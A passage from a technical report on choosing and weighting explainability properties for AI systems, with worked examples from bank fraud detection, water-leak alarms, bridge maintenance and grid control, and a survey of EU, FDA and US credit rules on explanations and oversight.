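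### Weighting improvements

In Saaty's method, users judge which property is more important and by how much. The Government Analysis Function considers weights invalid if they are based on perceived importance, because they ignore how much the options differ. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British government's appraisal manual, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them.

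Swing weighting fixes this by having people compare the value of moving from the worst level to the best on each property. The pump company might ask whether catching 99% of faults instead of 95% is worth twice as much as cutting the error rate at the worst site from 15% to 8%. People can compare these improvements two at a time, so the calculation above still works. General ratings of importance, such as those in the survey of explanation experts, can't replace these comparisons because they don't refer to any particular improvement.

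This is another reason to set the standards before the weights. Each standard sets the bottom of a range, so raising it makes the remaining improvement smaller and usually less valuable. If the company also fixes the top of each range in advance, it can agree on the weights before anyone knows which detector would score highest under them.

### The fraud detector and its close scores

Mestre and colleagues describe their bank fraud case in enough detail to show how much the weights matter. They scored five explanation methods for a model that checks about 4.2 million card payments a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent. The methods were rule extraction, SHAP, counterfactual explanations, LIME (which fits a simple model around one case) and prototypes (similar past payments).

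They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined the ratings into scores for three groups of stakeholders:

- Compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability
- Users = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability
- Developers = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × ease of debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

Because the model blocks payments without asking a person first, they multiplied the compliance score by 1.15 and the user score by 1.10, with a maximum of 5. They then weighted the groups 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The last two columns below apply other weights to the same scores:

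| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Weights 0.35, 0.45, 0.2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | **3.90** | 3.80 | 3.89 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | 3.79 | **3.97** |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | **3.92** | 3.75 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| Prototypes | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.43 |

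Each set of weights ranks a different method first. Moving 0.023 of the weight from compliance to users puts counterfactuals ahead of rule extraction, and nobody can state preferences that precisely. Mestre and colleagues did not test other weights and list this as future work.

The ratings are as uncertain as the weights, because the researchers based them on published work and did not measure explanations from this model. If they had given SHAP a 4 for comprehensibility instead of a 3, its total would have risen from 3.82 to 4.09, and it would have ranked first.

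The multipliers were supposed to emphasise compliance and users, but they also moved SHAP ahead of counterfactuals, even though SHAP's strongest score is for developers. Without them, counterfactuals would have scored 3.66 and SHAP 3.50. Counterfactuals already had the maximum user score, so they couldn't gain from the user multiplier.

The bank's 200-millisecond limit, which includes the time to produce an explanation, determined the choice of explanation method for live payments. SHAP takes under 50 milliseconds and counterfactuals about 100, but rule extraction has to run offline. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't represent hard limits like this one and suggest adding them. In the procedure above, the limit would have been a minimum standard, so rule extraction would not have been scored for this use.

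The choice of SHAP may not carry over to deep learning. The fraud model is an ensemble of 250 decision trees, and the software uses the tree structure to calculate exact Shapley values quickly. A deep network has no such structure, so its explanations may be slower or less exact. The bank is a representative profile, not a real deployment, so even the timings are approximate.

### Combining explanations by rank

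When no method is best on every measure, one option is to combine several. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combined SHAP, LIME and Anchors. For each prediction, they measured the complexity, faithfulness and stability of the three explanations, then weighted each method by how close its results were to the best on every measure and how far from the worst.

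The weights determine how much each method contributes to a combined ranking of the inputs. An input gets 1 point from a method that ranks it first, 1/4 for second, 1/9 for third and so on. Suppose SHAP has a weight of 0.5, LIME 0.3 and Anchors 0.2. If they rank an input first, second and third respectively, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.60.

The researchers tested the method on random forests for three credit data sets, one on breast cancer and one on depression among students. These are the average ranks of the combined explanation and SHAP among the four explanations, where 1 is best:

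| Data set | Complexity: combined, SHAP | Stability: combined, SHAP | Faithfulness: combined, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.6, 3.4 | 2.4, 1.0 | 2.1, 2.0 |
| Taiwan credit | 1.8, 2.9 | 2.9, 1.0 | 2.2, 2.5 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 1.4, 3.4 | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 1.1, 3.0 | 3.0, 1.0 | 1.8, 1.9 |
| Student depression | 2.0, 3.5 | 3.0, 1.1 | 2.6, 2.3 |

The combined explanation was always first or second on complexity, while SHAP was always the most stable. Faithfulness results were mixed, and most of the differences could be due to chance because each average covers only five or ten predictions. The researchers mainly aimed to avoid the worst result on any measure, but on the PAKDD2010 data the combined explanation tied for worst on faithfulness, and it was worst outright when they calculated the weights another way.

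Its advantage on complexity is also less impressive than it looks. The formula gives the same score to every tie-free ranking of the same inputs, so it can distinguish explanations only by their ties. The result also depended on how the researchers combined the rankings. When they used Condorcet voting, which compares inputs two at a time, the combined explanation was the worst on complexity for all five data sets.

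Chatterjee and colleagues weighted the three measures equally because they had no basis for other weights. Their method takes about as long as running SHAP several times. If a company uses the method, each component should first meet the minimum standard for faithfulness. Otherwise the combination may include an explanation that the company would have rejected if judged alone.

### When stakeholders disagree

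Averaging people's weights can hide a disagreement. Suppose the bank's compliance officers, fraud analysts and engineers each give their own group's score a weight of 0.6 and the other two scores 0.2 each. By the ratings above, compliance officers would choose rule extraction, analysts would choose counterfactuals, and engineers would choose SHAP. The average weights are equal, so SHAP ranks first overall, although it ranks fourth of five for the analysts.

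It is better to calculate the result separately for each group. If one option ranks first for every group, the groups don't need to agree on the weights. If they choose different options, they may be making different decisions, and each group can then have its own explanation, as at the bank. A compromise is necessary only when everyone has to use the same system.

Minimum standards can be harder to agree on. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people without AI expertise set limits on unfairness for a credit-rating model. Their limits were generally strict but varied from person to person. A company can adopt the strictest limit if one of the models it is considering meets it. If none does, someone has to decide whose limit to relax, and should explain that decision to the people who bear the risk.

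Some disagreements are about facts. If two engineers disagree about how a detector will perform at a new site, testing it there would help more than discussing weights.

### Properties that count twice

ACT Treasury, the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, warns that overlapping criteria lead to double counting. If a company gives equal weight to reliability, fairness and privacy, each counts for a third of the score. If it then adds "robustness" as a fourth equal criterion but tests it in the same way as reliability, reliability in effect counts for half.

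Grouping related properties limits double counting. In the fraud case, the ratings for auditability and traceability have a correlation of 0.91 across the five methods, but together they can't contribute more than the compliance weight. Sovrano and colleagues similarly averaged the properties within each category so that categories with more properties would not dominate. However, Mestre and colleagues counted efficiency twice, once in the developers' score and again when they divided each total by a cost based on the same rating.

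*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends keeping correlated criteria unless there is a clear causal link. Faithful explanations may often be stable too, for example, but a company still needs to test both properties.

It helps to ask whether people would still want one property if the other were already satisfactory. In the pump example, causality deserves its own weight if engineers want it so they can tell which repair will work. If they want it only because a model that relies on causes might work better at new sites, transferability already covers that benefit, and the company should drop causality. The remaining weights are then 0.67 for reliability and 0.33 for transferability.

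### Recording the reasons

Vermeire and colleagues recommend documenting the analysis as well as the choice, including the disadvantages and risks of the chosen method. For a weighted decision, the record should contain the minimum standards and their sources, the test results, each group's weights, and the smallest change in weights that would change which method is chosen. A later reviewer can then check whether new evidence affects the decision.

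A table of weighted scores doesn't clearly show why one option won. Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, suggest explaining the result with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the winner's disadvantages. In their example, a BMW beats a Honda although it costs more and uses more fuel. Those disadvantages reduce its relative score by 0.04, while its better safety rating adds 0.07. Safety alone therefore explains the choice, and the explanation can leave out the BMW's greater comfort.

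The same calculation works for the fraud detector. With the original weights, rule extraction gains 0.44 over SHAP on compliance and loses 0.36 on the other two scores combined. Against counterfactuals, it gains 0.90 on compliance and loses 0.86 on users. The bank could therefore record that rule extraction had the highest total only because of compliance, that moving 0.023 of the weight to users would reverse the result, and that rule extraction was too slow for live payments in any case.

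## Which properties come first in physical infrastructure

For bridges, water networks and power grids, the order of the desiderata depends mainly on what people do with the model's output. Reliability comes first when the output is an alarm. Reliability and transferability both come first when a company uses the alarm on another asset, such as a second bridge or pump. Causality becomes essential when the model helps choose a repair or control action. This order rests on reasoning about the consequences of errors. Nobody has measured it, and the 2022 survey of explanation experts did not include infrastructure.

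### What infrastructure systems have in common

Serious failures are rare, so engineers have few examples for training or testing. Their rarity also means that most alarms can be false even when the detector is good. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, 100,000 checks will produce 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are real. Operators need to tell quickly which alarms to act on, and an explanation may help.

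Assets also age and differ from one another. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) use a model in which, without maintenance, 6.2% of the part of a steel girder that is in the best condition drops to the next condition each year. After ten years, about 53% of a new girder would still be in the best condition. A network trained when the bridge was new would then face a distribution shift even on the same bridge.

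Engineers know part of the physics of a water network. The water that enters a junction has to leave it, and friction lowers the pressure along a pipe. But engineers rarely know how much water each household is using or how rough the inside of an old pipe has become. They can use the known equations to simulate failures that have never happened, which helps with the shortage of real examples, but any wrong assumption about the pipes carries over into the simulated data.

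The time available to act varies widely across infrastructure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, a 2025 paper on control rooms, warns that congested power lines can trigger cascading failures and a large blackout, so operators may have only minutes to act. Someone planning bridge repairs has months, so a single ranking of properties would not work for all infrastructure.

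Finally, infrastructure failures harm many people at once. When a substation fails, everyone connected to it loses power, including people who had no say in the choice of model and cannot easily switch to another network. A missed fault usually does far more harm than an unnecessary inspection. That justifies a limit on how many faults a model may miss.

### An order for each task

| Task | Properties that need a minimum standard | What matters next | What can count for less |
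|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm on a familiar asset | Reliability, with separate limits for missed faults and false alarms | Informativeness, especially about where to look | Causality |
| Use the alarm on another asset | Reliability and transferability, judged on the worst asset | Informativeness | Causality, unless it improves transfer |
| Choose a repair | Causality and reliability | Informativeness about costs and alternatives | Speed |
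| Choose a control action within minutes | Causality, reliability under stress, and speed | Comprehensibility | Completeness of the explanation |
| Investigate a failure | Faithfulness | Completeness | Speed |

Any explanation that people use also has to meet a minimum standard for faithfulness, whatever the task.

For alarms, detecting faults reliably comes before comprehensibility, because an explanation appears only when there is an alarm. If the detector misses a crack, the operator receives neither, even if the explanation method is perfect. Comprehensibility still matters because operators may ignore an alarm they don't understand.

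Causality can matter less for a model that only raises alarms, because someone normally inspects the asset before repairing it, as a crew would after an alarm from the turbine-blade networks. But a model used to choose repairs or control actions has to predict how they will affect the system. Records of past actions can mislead here, as they did in the pipe inspection example.

The same two models can therefore rank differently for two tasks. Suppose model A catches 96% of burst pipes, but its estimates of repair effects come from ordinary company records. Model B catches 90%, and a trial has confirmed its estimates of each repair's effect. A company that requires an alarm to catch 95% of bursts should use A for the alarm. It should use B to choose repairs, provided that B's estimates are accurate enough, because a higher detection rate does not improve A's estimates of repair effects.

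### When fairness moves up the order

Fairness matters little for an alarm on one of several identical pumps in a treatment plant, but a model that decides whose pipes a company repairs first needs to meet a minimum standard of fairness.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 pipes and 20 leaks a year. Residents report 90% of the leaks in the first district and 60% in the second, so the company records 18 leaks in the first and 12 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate the first district's pipes as riskier, and the company will send crews there first, although the pipes in both districts are equally likely to leak. Testing the model on more of the same records would seem to confirm its ranking. Attributions might show that the model uses location, but not that people report leaks at different rates. To find that out, the company would have to inspect a random sample of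 pipes in both districts.

The water company also has to decide what fair treatment means. Ranking repairs by the property damage they prevent favours areas with expensive buildings, while ranking them by the number of people affected favours dense areas. The company could instead aim for similar hours without water in every district, with priority for hospitals. It can then measure those hours and set a limit on the difference between districts.

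*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) studies a related problem in electricity markets. The owner of a cheap generator may want to know why the grid operator used a more expensive one. British market participants call such a decision a "skip", and complaints about skips have put pressure on the operator to be more open.

One method finds the smallest change in electricity demand that would have led a grid operator's software to use a given generator. In one small example, the cheapest of five generators supplied only 234 of the 500 megawatts it could produce. It would have supplied 400 if demand at one location had been 190 megawatts instead of 140. That increase would have relieved one congested line, but not the line with the highest congestion price, so someone who looked only at the prices might have blamed the wrong line.

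The method explains an optimiser with known equations, not a trained network. It also explains one decision at a time, so a regulator checking for unfair treatment would still need to compare skip rates across companies.

### A water-network alarm with a fingerprint

Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, developed an explanation for alarms about leaks and faulty sensors. Confusing the two is expensive, because a company could dig up a street when it only needed to replace a sensor. Their counterfactual fingerprint is a list of the changes in sensor readings that would have prevented the alarm. The calculation has four steps:

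1. **Estimate each reading from the others.** For every sensor, a linear regression trained on fault-free data predicts the reading from the other sensors' previous readings.
2. **Check for an alarm.** The system raises one if any actual reading differs from its estimate by more than a set limit. The limit can be slightly above the largest error in the fault-free data.
3. **Find the closest normal state.** The software searches past fault-free readings for the set that would have prevented the alarm with the smallest total change across the sensors.
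4. **Subtract.** The fingerprint is that normal state minus the actual readings.

If x is the list of actual readings and x* is the closest normal state, the fingerprint is:

δ = x* − x, where x* minimises Σ|x*ᵢ − xᵢ| among the recorded states that would prevent the alarm

These invented pressures, in metres of water, show the difference between the two kinds of event:

| | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Sensor D |
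|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest normal state | 50 | 48 | 45 | 40 |
| Readings during a leak near B | 49 | 43 | 42 | 39 |
| Fingerprint of the leak | +1 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| Readings when sensor B is faulty | 50 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| Fingerprint of the sensor fault | 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

A leak draws extra water through the surrounding pipes. Faster flow loses more pressure to friction, so pressure falls at many sensors, usually most at those near the leak. A faulty sensor doesn't affect the water, so only its own reading needs correcting.

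The published formula doesn't quite match this account. It changes the previous readings, which the system uses for its estimates, but not the current ones. The estimate for each sensor also excludes that sensor's own readings, so correcting a faulty sensor's previous reading would not cancel its alarm. However, the paper's examples show the largest change at the faulty sensor, so the software may work differently from the formula. An engineer who wants to use the method should check this first.

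Artelt and colleagues then trained a decision tree to tell leaks from sensor faults by their fingerprints, and a baseline tree to do the same using the differences between the estimated and actual readings. They tested both on simulated versions of two standard water networks. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For leaks, the F1 score combines the share of a tree's "leak" labels that are correct with the share of leaks it labels correctly. The score for sensor faults is calculated the same way.

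| Network and event | Tree using fingerprints | Baseline tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, leaks | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Hanoi, sensor faults | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| L-Town, leaks | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| L-Town, small leaks only | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| L-Town, sensor faults | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The Hanoi network had four pressure sensors and one flow sensor. The baseline correctly labelled only 17% of its sensor faults and labelled the rest as leaks. Fingerprints were less successful on one type of fault, random sensor noise, scoring 0.71.

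L-Town is more realistic, with 661 junctions and 29 pressure sensors. The researchers trained the trees on one version of the network and tested them on another with different water use and some closed valves. This is a modest test of transferability, because both versions are simulations of the same network and the test included only 35 leak scenarios.

The advantage also depended on the type of classifier. With nearest neighbours, which labels an event by its similarity to past events, the baseline did almost as well as fingerprints on L-Town, so the differences between estimated and actual readings must have contained most of the necessary information. Fingerprints made that information easier for a small, readable tree to use. On Hanoi, fingerprints helped nearest neighbours too, raising the score for leaks from 0.72 to 0.99.

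These scores cover only events that had already triggered an alarm, and detection in L-Town was much weaker for small leaks than for large ones. The paper reports a true-positive figure of 0.58 for small leaks and 1.00 for large ones. This seems to be the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of leaks detected, because the true-positive and false-positive figures add up to 1. The average detection delay was 3,090 for small leaks and zero for large ones. The paper doesn't state the unit, but 3,090 would be about two days in minutes or eleven days in the network's five-minute steps. A company should improve its detection of small leaks before it works on explaining the alarms.

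The study's detector used linear regressions, so the results don't show that fingerprints work for deep learning. A neural network could replace the regressions, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't test the fingerprints with operators, and they call such a test an essential next step. The classifier has only two categories, leak and sensor fault, so it would have to label a broken pump as one or the other. Operators would need a third option for events that fit neither.

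### A bridge maintenance policy with one rule

American bridge inspectors record what proportion of each part of a bridge is in each of four condition states, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Moayyedi and Yang looked for a policy that maps these proportions to one of five yearly actions for steel girders: do nothing, maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace.

They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves a policy through trial and error, here in a simulator. This kind of training usually works by making many small adjustments, which is difficult with an ordinary decision tree because its rules are strictly yes or no. The researchers therefore started with a "soft" tree that sends each case partly down both branches, and gradually sharpened the splits during training. A penalty pushed unhelpful weights towards zero, and they then removed branches that no longer mattered. The tree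 had room for 1,023 splits and finished with one:

Repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ ≤ 3.88. Otherwise, maintain.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the girder in the best and second-best states. The second term makes little difference, so the rule amounts to repairing the girder when less than about 70% of it is in the best state.

The researchers compared the policies by their average lifetime cost, which includes the risk of failure. Each test used 1,000 simulated starting conditions, and costs are in arbitrary units per foot of girder:

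| Policy | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,541 | – |
| One rule | 1,594 | 1,591 |
| One rule, plus rehabilitation if over 10% is in the worst state | – | 1,561 |
| Conventional method based on estimated reliability | – | 1,759 |
| Conventional method based on the most common state | – | 2,133 |

The rule cost about 3% more than the neural network and 10% to 25% less than the conventional methods. This supports Rudin's case for transparent models, at least where a simple policy is nearly optimal. But a penalty ten times as strong simplified the soft tree too much, raising its average cost from 1,577 to 3,754.

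A reader can see at once that the rule never recommends rehabilitation, even for a girder entirely in the worst state. An agency that objects can add its own trigger, as in the third row. Doing so reduced the average cost slightly, though the reduction could be due to chance.

People can still misread a transparent rule. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough if the best state is more common than the second-best. But for a girder with 60% in the best state and 40% in the second-best, their formula gives 3.17, and any value below 3.88 means repair. Even a one-line rule needs a comprehensibility test with the people who will use it.

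Transparency also doesn't establish causality. The researchers modeled natural deterioration from published data, but assumed how much each action would improve a girder, what it would cost, and what a failure would cost. If repairs work less well than assumed, someone could follow the rule correctly and still waste money. The researchers say the policy may not suit real bridges until the bridges' owners have thoroughly checked these assumptions.

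### Power-grid controllers and their explanations

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how equipment connects inside a substation, which sends power along other routes. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to choose such actions on a small simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They then trained a decision tree to imitate the network, using only data from moments when at least one line was above 85% of its limit.

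Dmitruka and Freivalds tested the tree and the network on 100 new scenarios of up to three weeks each. The tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 scenarios, the network in 37, and a policy of doing nothing in 3. They suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes chose a poor action when it rated several actions about equally. The tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. More training, or always taking the network's highest-rated action, might narrow the gap.

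The tree's choice matched the network's top choice in only 78.3% of test states, so the tree would be an unreliable explanation of the network. The network also relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. An operator who reads the tree may therefore form a false idea of how the network works. If the company replaces the network with the tree, the mismatch no longer matters, and the tree should be judged on its own performance.

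That performance isn't good enough for unsupervised use, since 41 of the 100 scenarios still ended early. In one scenario the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The researchers also warn that rules about connections may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. People can inspect the tree, but it has 100 possible endings and takes up to 18 steps to reach one, so it is hardly readable in an emergency.

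An explanation of what an action will do may serve operators better. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes an AI system that plans how to reconnect customers after a power cut. In one example on a standard test grid, it recommended reconnecting three groups of customers in a particular order. According to the explanation, the plan was feasible, would restore one critical load, and would cause no overloads or voltage violations. The plan also scored highest of the candidates on the amount of load restored, weighted by importance.

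An operator can check these claims by running a separate simulation. The claims describe the plan's consequences, which is what causality requires here, but not how the AI came up with the plan. However, a better plan may be missing from the candidates, and after a storm the simulator may still include lines that have come down.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes AI decision support in transmission operators' control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools, gives operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose.

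### What security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), came from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and partners including agencies from Australia, Britain and Germany.

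The agencies consider poor explainability a practical risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and can lengthen recovery after a failure. They advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs and to explore interpretable models where possible. But they call it "an open question" whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology.

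They are more definite about oversight. They want people involved in critical decisions and urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. These checks help guard against unfaithful explanations because the evidence doesn't come from the model.

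The agencies recommend fail-safes that return control to conventional automation or to people when performance or safety falls below set thresholds. Operators should plan how to bypass or replace the AI and cover its failure in their emergency procedures. This works only if staff can still run the equipment without the AI, and the agencies warn that relying on AI may erode that ability.

They also advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults, as in the calculation that gave 9%. False alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, the agencies require false alarms to be rare and to come with context. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, none of which measures the quality of an explanation.

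### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It gives systems that monitor water pressure as a possible example.

Researchers sometimes describe the law's high-risk category too broadly. Artelt and colleagues say it covers AI in critical infrastructure, such as water networks, and *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) says much the same about power grids. A leak alarm that protects the water supply could well qualify as a safety component, but software that only helps plan bridge maintenance over the next decade might not. The software's owner should get legal advice before assuming either way.

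For high-risk systems, the 2024 text includes these duties:

- **Transparency (Article 13).** The company that supplies the system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
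- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it safely.
- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The system must perform consistently at an appropriate level. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make it robust.
- **Records (Article 12).** The system must be able to log events automatically.

Article 13 does not require a particular kind of explanation or a separate explanation for every output. Article 86, which gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation, excludes critical infrastructure. A household whose water pipe the company repairs last therefore has no right to an explanation under that article, although other laws may help. Sovrano and colleagues' ranking of explanation methods for Article 86 doesn't apply to these systems for the same reason.

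The duties for this category of high-risk system were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) says the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight remain the same. A company that buys a detector in 2026 will probably still be using it when these duties take effect, so it makes sense to include them among the minimum standards now.

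### Whether validation and fail-safes matter more than explanations

Some engineers would put validation and fail-safes ahead of any explanation. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line works whether or not anyone understands why the AI overloaded it. Explanations take time to read, may be unfaithful, and can persuade people to accept bad advice. This view fits the official summary of the joint guidance, in which the NSA (2025), one of the American agencies involved, lists six key measures. They include thorough testing, human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safes, but not explainability.

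The grid study also supports this position. Being able to read the tree did not prevent the overload, and Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that even this tree would need filters to block dangerous actions, checks on what would happen if a component failed, and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

However, validation can't easily rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent, realistic emergencies with no failures. No operator has that many real ones, so most would have to come from a simulator, whose designers may have left out the condition that causes the next failure. An explanation can sometimes expose a dependence that the tests didn't cover, such as the tree's reliance on how equipment is connected, which engineers can then test.

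Fail-safes have a similar limitation, because someone has to specify in advance what counts as unsafe. A limit on line loading won't detect a repair programme that neglects one district. Some systems also have no safe state to return to. A factory can often stop a machine, but cutting off a city's water or electricity causes the harm that the operator is trying to prevent.

For alarms and fast control, the opposing view is largely right. A company should pay first for testing, independent limits and a fallback that staff have practised, and it should reject a controller that lacks them, however good its explanations are. The opposing view is weaker for repairs and long-term planning, because planners have time to question the reasons for a decision, a mistake may take years to show up in the results, and no automatic cut-off will catch it.

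## How the order differs in medicine, credit, science and general-purpose AI

The order of the desiderata changes again outside infrastructure. Reliability and transferability matter most for a diagnosis aid, while software that helps choose a treatment also needs causality. American lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit. Causality and novelty are more useful to scientists than to others, and auditors of general-purpose AI want faithful and fairly complete accounts of a model's internals. The law determines much of the order in credit, but the order in the other three fields is based mostly on argument.

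### Medicine: diagnosis and treatment

Suppose a network looks for tumours in chest scans to help a radiologist decide whether to order a biopsy. A missed tumour delays treatment, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary procedure. A hospital can test the network directly, because biopsies and later scans show which patients had cancer. The network should therefore meet minimum standards for both kinds of error on each type of scanner and for each major group of patients. Causality can count for less, since a shadow on a scan can reveal a tumour without causing it.

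A model that recommends a drug has to predict what the drug will do. Suppose a drug lowers patient A's risk of a stroke from 30% to 28% and patient B's from 12% to 6%. A model that ranks patients by risk puts A first, although B would benefit three times as much. As with the pneumonia model, good predictions under usual care are not enough, so causality needs its own minimum standard. Evidence of the drug's effect can come from a trial, or from records plus assumptions about how doctors chose who got the drug.

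The American regulator draws its main line elsewhere. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
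2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion keeps much of the deep learning used in diagnosis under the device rules. Software that measures a nodule on a scan, detects an irregular heartbeat or finds a mutation in a genetic sequence still counts as a device, however good its explanations are.

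The FDA considers software for time-critical decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, the agency doesn't intend to apply the device rules to software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The agency's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which increases when they have to act quickly.

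The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by providing a plain-language summary of the method, a description of the data and the results of validation studies. Doctors can then judge whether the data represent their own patients and whether the software is untested on some groups. The FDA also recommends that the software flag problems with each patient's data, such as missing or corrupted inputs. In this report's terms, much of this is evidence about transferability and translucence, not an account of how the model computed its output. The recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

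These rules don't separate diagnosis from treatment. The FDA doesn't intend to apply the device rules to software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, including possible drugs, from a patient's diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and preferences. The rules do apply if the software also analyses brain scans, but predicting a drug's effects is no easier without the scans. Many of the FDA's examples of exempt software apply published clinical guidelines, which may be based on trials. Even so, a hospital should not treat an exemption as evidence that a model has estimated the effects of treatment correctly.

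Less is known about what clinicians want. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted wanted less detail, yet the radiologists in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues were most accurate when given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. The tasks differed, but the results are a reason to measure doctors' decisions as well as ask what they prefer.

### Credit: reasons that applicants can check and act on

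When a lender's model refuses a loan by mistake, the applicant loses the loan and the lender loses a good customer. The lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it can easily test an explanation of the refusal by changing the application and running the model again.

In credit, American law makes faithfulness a minimum standard. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule on refusal notices, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment. Other properties can count for less. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it accepts a reason as brief as "length of residence", without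 requiring the lender to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the regulation. The rules on fairness changed more. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that Regulation B stopped referring to disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral) on 21 July 2026. The law firm says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's interpretation. A lender that sets a limit on unequal approval rates now has less support from this regulation, so it should record its own reasons for the limit.

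Besides exposing discrimination, refusal notices can help applicants find mistakes in their records or learn what to change before applying again. A list of the inputs with the largest attributions may not help with either.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested such lists on public loan data. In one test, a logistic regression rejected 56.1% of the 5,842 people in a data set from FICO. Of those rejected, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one input, and 36.8% would have needed to change two or more at once. The other 22.2% could not have gained approval through any change open to them.

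The researchers then listed each refused applicant's four highest-ranked inputs. 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no input that could win approval by itself. Much of this was due to the model, since 59.0% of refused applicants had no such input to list. For the other 41.0%, the SHAP list included at least one about 55% of the time and the LIME list about 18%. Ignoring inputs that nobody can change, such as age, raised the SHAP figure to about 72%.

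Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by a responsiveness score instead:

Responsiveness of an input = possible changes to it that lead to approval / all possible changes to it

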